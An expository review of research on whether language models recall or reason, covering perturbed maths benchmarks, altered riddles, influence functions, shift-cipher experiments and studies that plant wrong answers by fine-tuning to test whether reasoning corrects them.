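A memorised answer fits only the original question, so researchers can change the question and see whether the model's answer changes to match. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers in 50 different ways. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For GPT-4o, though, the drop was negligible.

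The pattern fits contamination, but the original problems may have had slightly easier numbers, which would raise every model's score on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce it. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores, for example, were more than 12 points apart. If a model has an independent 80 percent chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 problems will typically differ by about 18 points.

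Another version of the test included an irrelevant detail. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This is a serious error, but not clear evidence of a memorised answer, since the model did the arithmetic for the new numbers. It may instead have memorised a habit of using every number in a word problem.

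Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81, but in base 9, which has no digit 9, it is 82. They also checked that each model understood the change by asking a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did much worse on the tasks under the new rules than under the usual ones. It was better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common in computing and so presumably in the training data.

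Changing a rule can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. A musician asked to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key, for instance, might recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. GPT-4 and the other models also did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, so they had some general skill as well as memorised procedures.

These methods can reveal when a model is using memory in tasks that appear to need reasoning, but they are less useful for ordinary facts. Changing "Australia" to "Canada" in a question about capitals just requires the model to recall another fact, so it does not test whether the model can apply the same rule to a new case.

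### Familiar puzzles without the trick

Many people know the riddle of the cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave each riddle to nine models ten times. They also gave 100 people a few riddles each.

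| | Real riddles, correct (%) | Altered riddles, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

About 91 percent of the models' errors on altered riddles came from answering as if the riddle still contained a trick. All nine models were fairly recent, and all did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and usually gave the plain answer.

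The best evidence that memory was responsible comes from a completion test. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of every real riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to answer it correctly and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly, whereas general ability would have helped with both.

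None of the models had their reasoning mode on, so the result applies to nearly immediate answers. Two other tests, both from 2025, had similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating solutions that no longer fitted. *Recitation over Reasoning* tested 23 models on 158 subtly changed problems. Scores often fell by more than half, and long reasoning did not seem to help. Models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the changed ones.

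Some tests that use altered puzzles exaggerate how often models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used puzzles whose writers were told to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's solution, and to try another change if they did not. The failure rate therefore partly reflects how long the writers kept trying. An altered puzzle can also look like a misprint, so the original answer may be a sensible reply to what the person meant to ask.

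### Tracing an answer to its training documents

All of these tests infer what a model has memorised from its answers. With access to the training data, researchers can instead estimate which documents made a particular answer more likely. Retraining the model without each document in turn would give the exact effect but is far too expensive. *Influence functions* approximate it:

influence of document x ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

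The gradient ∇L(x) describes how the model's loss on the document changes with its weights θ. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The matrix H adjusts for the curvature of the training loss, and ∇f(θ) describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with the weights.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked five million training documents by influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. The factual questions included the height of Mount Everest and the year the Beinecke Library opened.

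For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the mathematics questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The mathematics answers relied more on documents that explain a method. For example, when the larger model calculated the slope of a line, at least one document showing how ranked in the top 100 for all 20 questions. The same documents also tended to influence the answers to many mathematics questions of the same type, whereas most factual answers depended on different documents.

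This is good evidence that recalling a fact and applying a procedure draw on different parts of the training data. It is less useful for telling whether a single answer was recalled or worked out. The five million documents were only a sample, so the models may have learned many of the other facts from documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues also left out the effects of fine-tuning. Outside researchers can't use the method on most commercial models because they don't have access to the training data.

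The models wrote out their steps for the mathematics questions but were asked for the facts directly. A useful next experiment would take a fact that a model gets right only after reasoning and trace the answer back to training documents. If the documents that state the fact mattered most, the reasoning probably helped the model retrieve it. If documents about related facts mattered most, the model more likely inferred the answer.

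### Memory, probability and noisy steps in one task

One answer can depend on memory and reasoning at the same time. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, showed this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". The task let them vary three things separately:

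- **The number of steps.** A letter shifted by n places needs n steps back or 26 − n steps forward, so a shift of 13 takes the most work.
- **Familiarity.** A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.
- **The probability of the answer.** The hidden text was sometimes an ordinary word, such as "mariner", and sometimes nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

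Suppose a model decodes a word by moving each letter one place at a time, and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. It would decode a seven-letter word correctly 0.99^7 = 93 percent of the time with a shift of 1, 0.99^28 = 75 percent with a shift of 4 and 0.99^91 = 40 percent with a shift of 13. A model that relied only on memory would do best at 13 and fail on rare shifts, while one that followed the rule perfectly would always be right.

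GPT-4's results matched none of these patterns exactly. It averaged 32 percent with a chain of thought and scored zero on most shifts without one. Its accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, but jumped at a shift of 13, where noisy reasoning alone should do worst. The next table compares the letters GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning with the answer it gave. It is calculated from the results for two shifts, with 100 examples in each row.

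| Hidden text | Shift | All letters right in the reasoning | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely word | 4 | 26 | 53 |
| Likely word | 13 | 16 | 70 |
| Nonsense | 4 | 21 | 8 |
| Nonsense | 13 | 16 | 26 |

GPT-4's reasoning was less accurate with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, as one would expect if each step could introduce an error. Yet its final answers were better at 13, so it must have reached them some other way, probably from memory. The probability of the answer also mattered. If the steps spelled "STAZ", the model might answer "STAY". This corrected many faulty chains when the right answer was a real word, but it introduced errors when the right answer was nonsense. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded 21 nonsense strings correctly in its reasoning but then gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them.

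The written letters still mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no chain of thought. They found similar trends in Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. All of these models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would work just as well on a newer model.

Several influences pushed GPT-4 towards "mariner", so it makes little sense to ask whether it recalled the word or worked it out. The difference between recall and reasoning is often one of degree. *Reasoning or Reciting?* reaches the same conclusion, partly because models that did well on the ordinary version of a task usually did well on the altered version too.

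A memorised error can still depend on the mechanisms a model uses to work out answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied small models that had learned some wrong answers in four-digit addition and in questions that combine two relations. When the models repeated those errors, they still used the mechanisms that produced correct answers to new problems.

Conversely, an answer that looks calculated may be recalled. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.1 had memorised two-digit sums, because it solved them almost perfectly wherever they appeared in a long piece of code. But it was also nearly perfect on three-digit sums, which it is much less likely to have memorised one by one, since there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and only 8,100 of two-digit numbers. The model may instead have memorised small pieces, such as the sums of single digits, and combined them, as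 people do.

### What reasoning does to a memorised answer

When a model has memorised a wrong answer, reasoning may correct it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested this by taking multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and fine-tuning it to associate each one with a planted wrong option. When the model was then allowed to reason, it gave the planted answer only some of the time. In a separate test, they added a misleading remark to the model's written reasoning, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured another option, and this also changed some answers. When the remark and the planted answer pointed to different options, the model sometimes chose one and sometimes the other.

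Planted answers had less effect in mathematics and logic, in larger models, and in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They had more effect in *distilled* models, which learn to reason by imitating another model's traces. Distilled models also more often wrote traces that argued for the planted answer. But the distilled and reinforcement-learning models came from different model families, so the training method may not be the only cause. A memory planted by fine-tuning on a single question may also behave differently from one acquired from many documents.

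Misleading remarks also had less effect in mathematics, which *Reasoning or Retrieval?* interprets as a sign that the models relied on their own reasoning. The remarks would also have little effect on a model that ignored its trace altogether. But such a model should have relied more on memory, and planted memories had only a weak effect, which makes the paper's interpretation more plausible.

Reasoning can also lead a model to give a memorised solution that conflicts with the question. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 simplified puzzles. One puzzle was based on Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits but stated that the rabbits were permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model classed this version as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and produced the usual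 Fibonacci sequence. When another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a model treated the statement as a typing error.

To separate such cases from misreadings, the researchers had another model judge whether the start of each trace reflected the changed condition. The table compares how an ordinary model and a reasoning model built from it did on the altered AIME problems.

| Model | Recognised the change (%) | Correct overall (%) | Correct when it recognised the change (%) |
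|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.6 | 45.8 | 59.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.8 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

The reasoning model recognised the change slightly more often but was less likely to answer correctly when it did. There were only 34 of these problems, and the margins of error overlap, although the altered MATH problems gave a similar result. When the reasoning models answered wrongly, their traces also grew more similar to the original solution as they went on. A trace could contain a fair amount of the original solution without losing accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 40 percent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the solution to the altered problem.

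A third possibility is that reasoning replaces a correct memorised answer with a wrong one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* found that telling GPT-4 to think step by step made it worse at giving finger positions for chords on a guitar or ukulele in standard tuning. GPT-4 may have memorised the positions without being able to derive them, so spelling out the derivation introduced errors. The instruction may also have led it to treat an easy task as harder than it was.

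When a model has memorised a wrong date, nothing in the question can correct it, whereas an altered puzzle states the condition that was changed. Reasoning can expose the error only if the model recalls another fact that conflicts with the date, such as that the person had not yet been born. The model may have no such fact stored about an obscure person.
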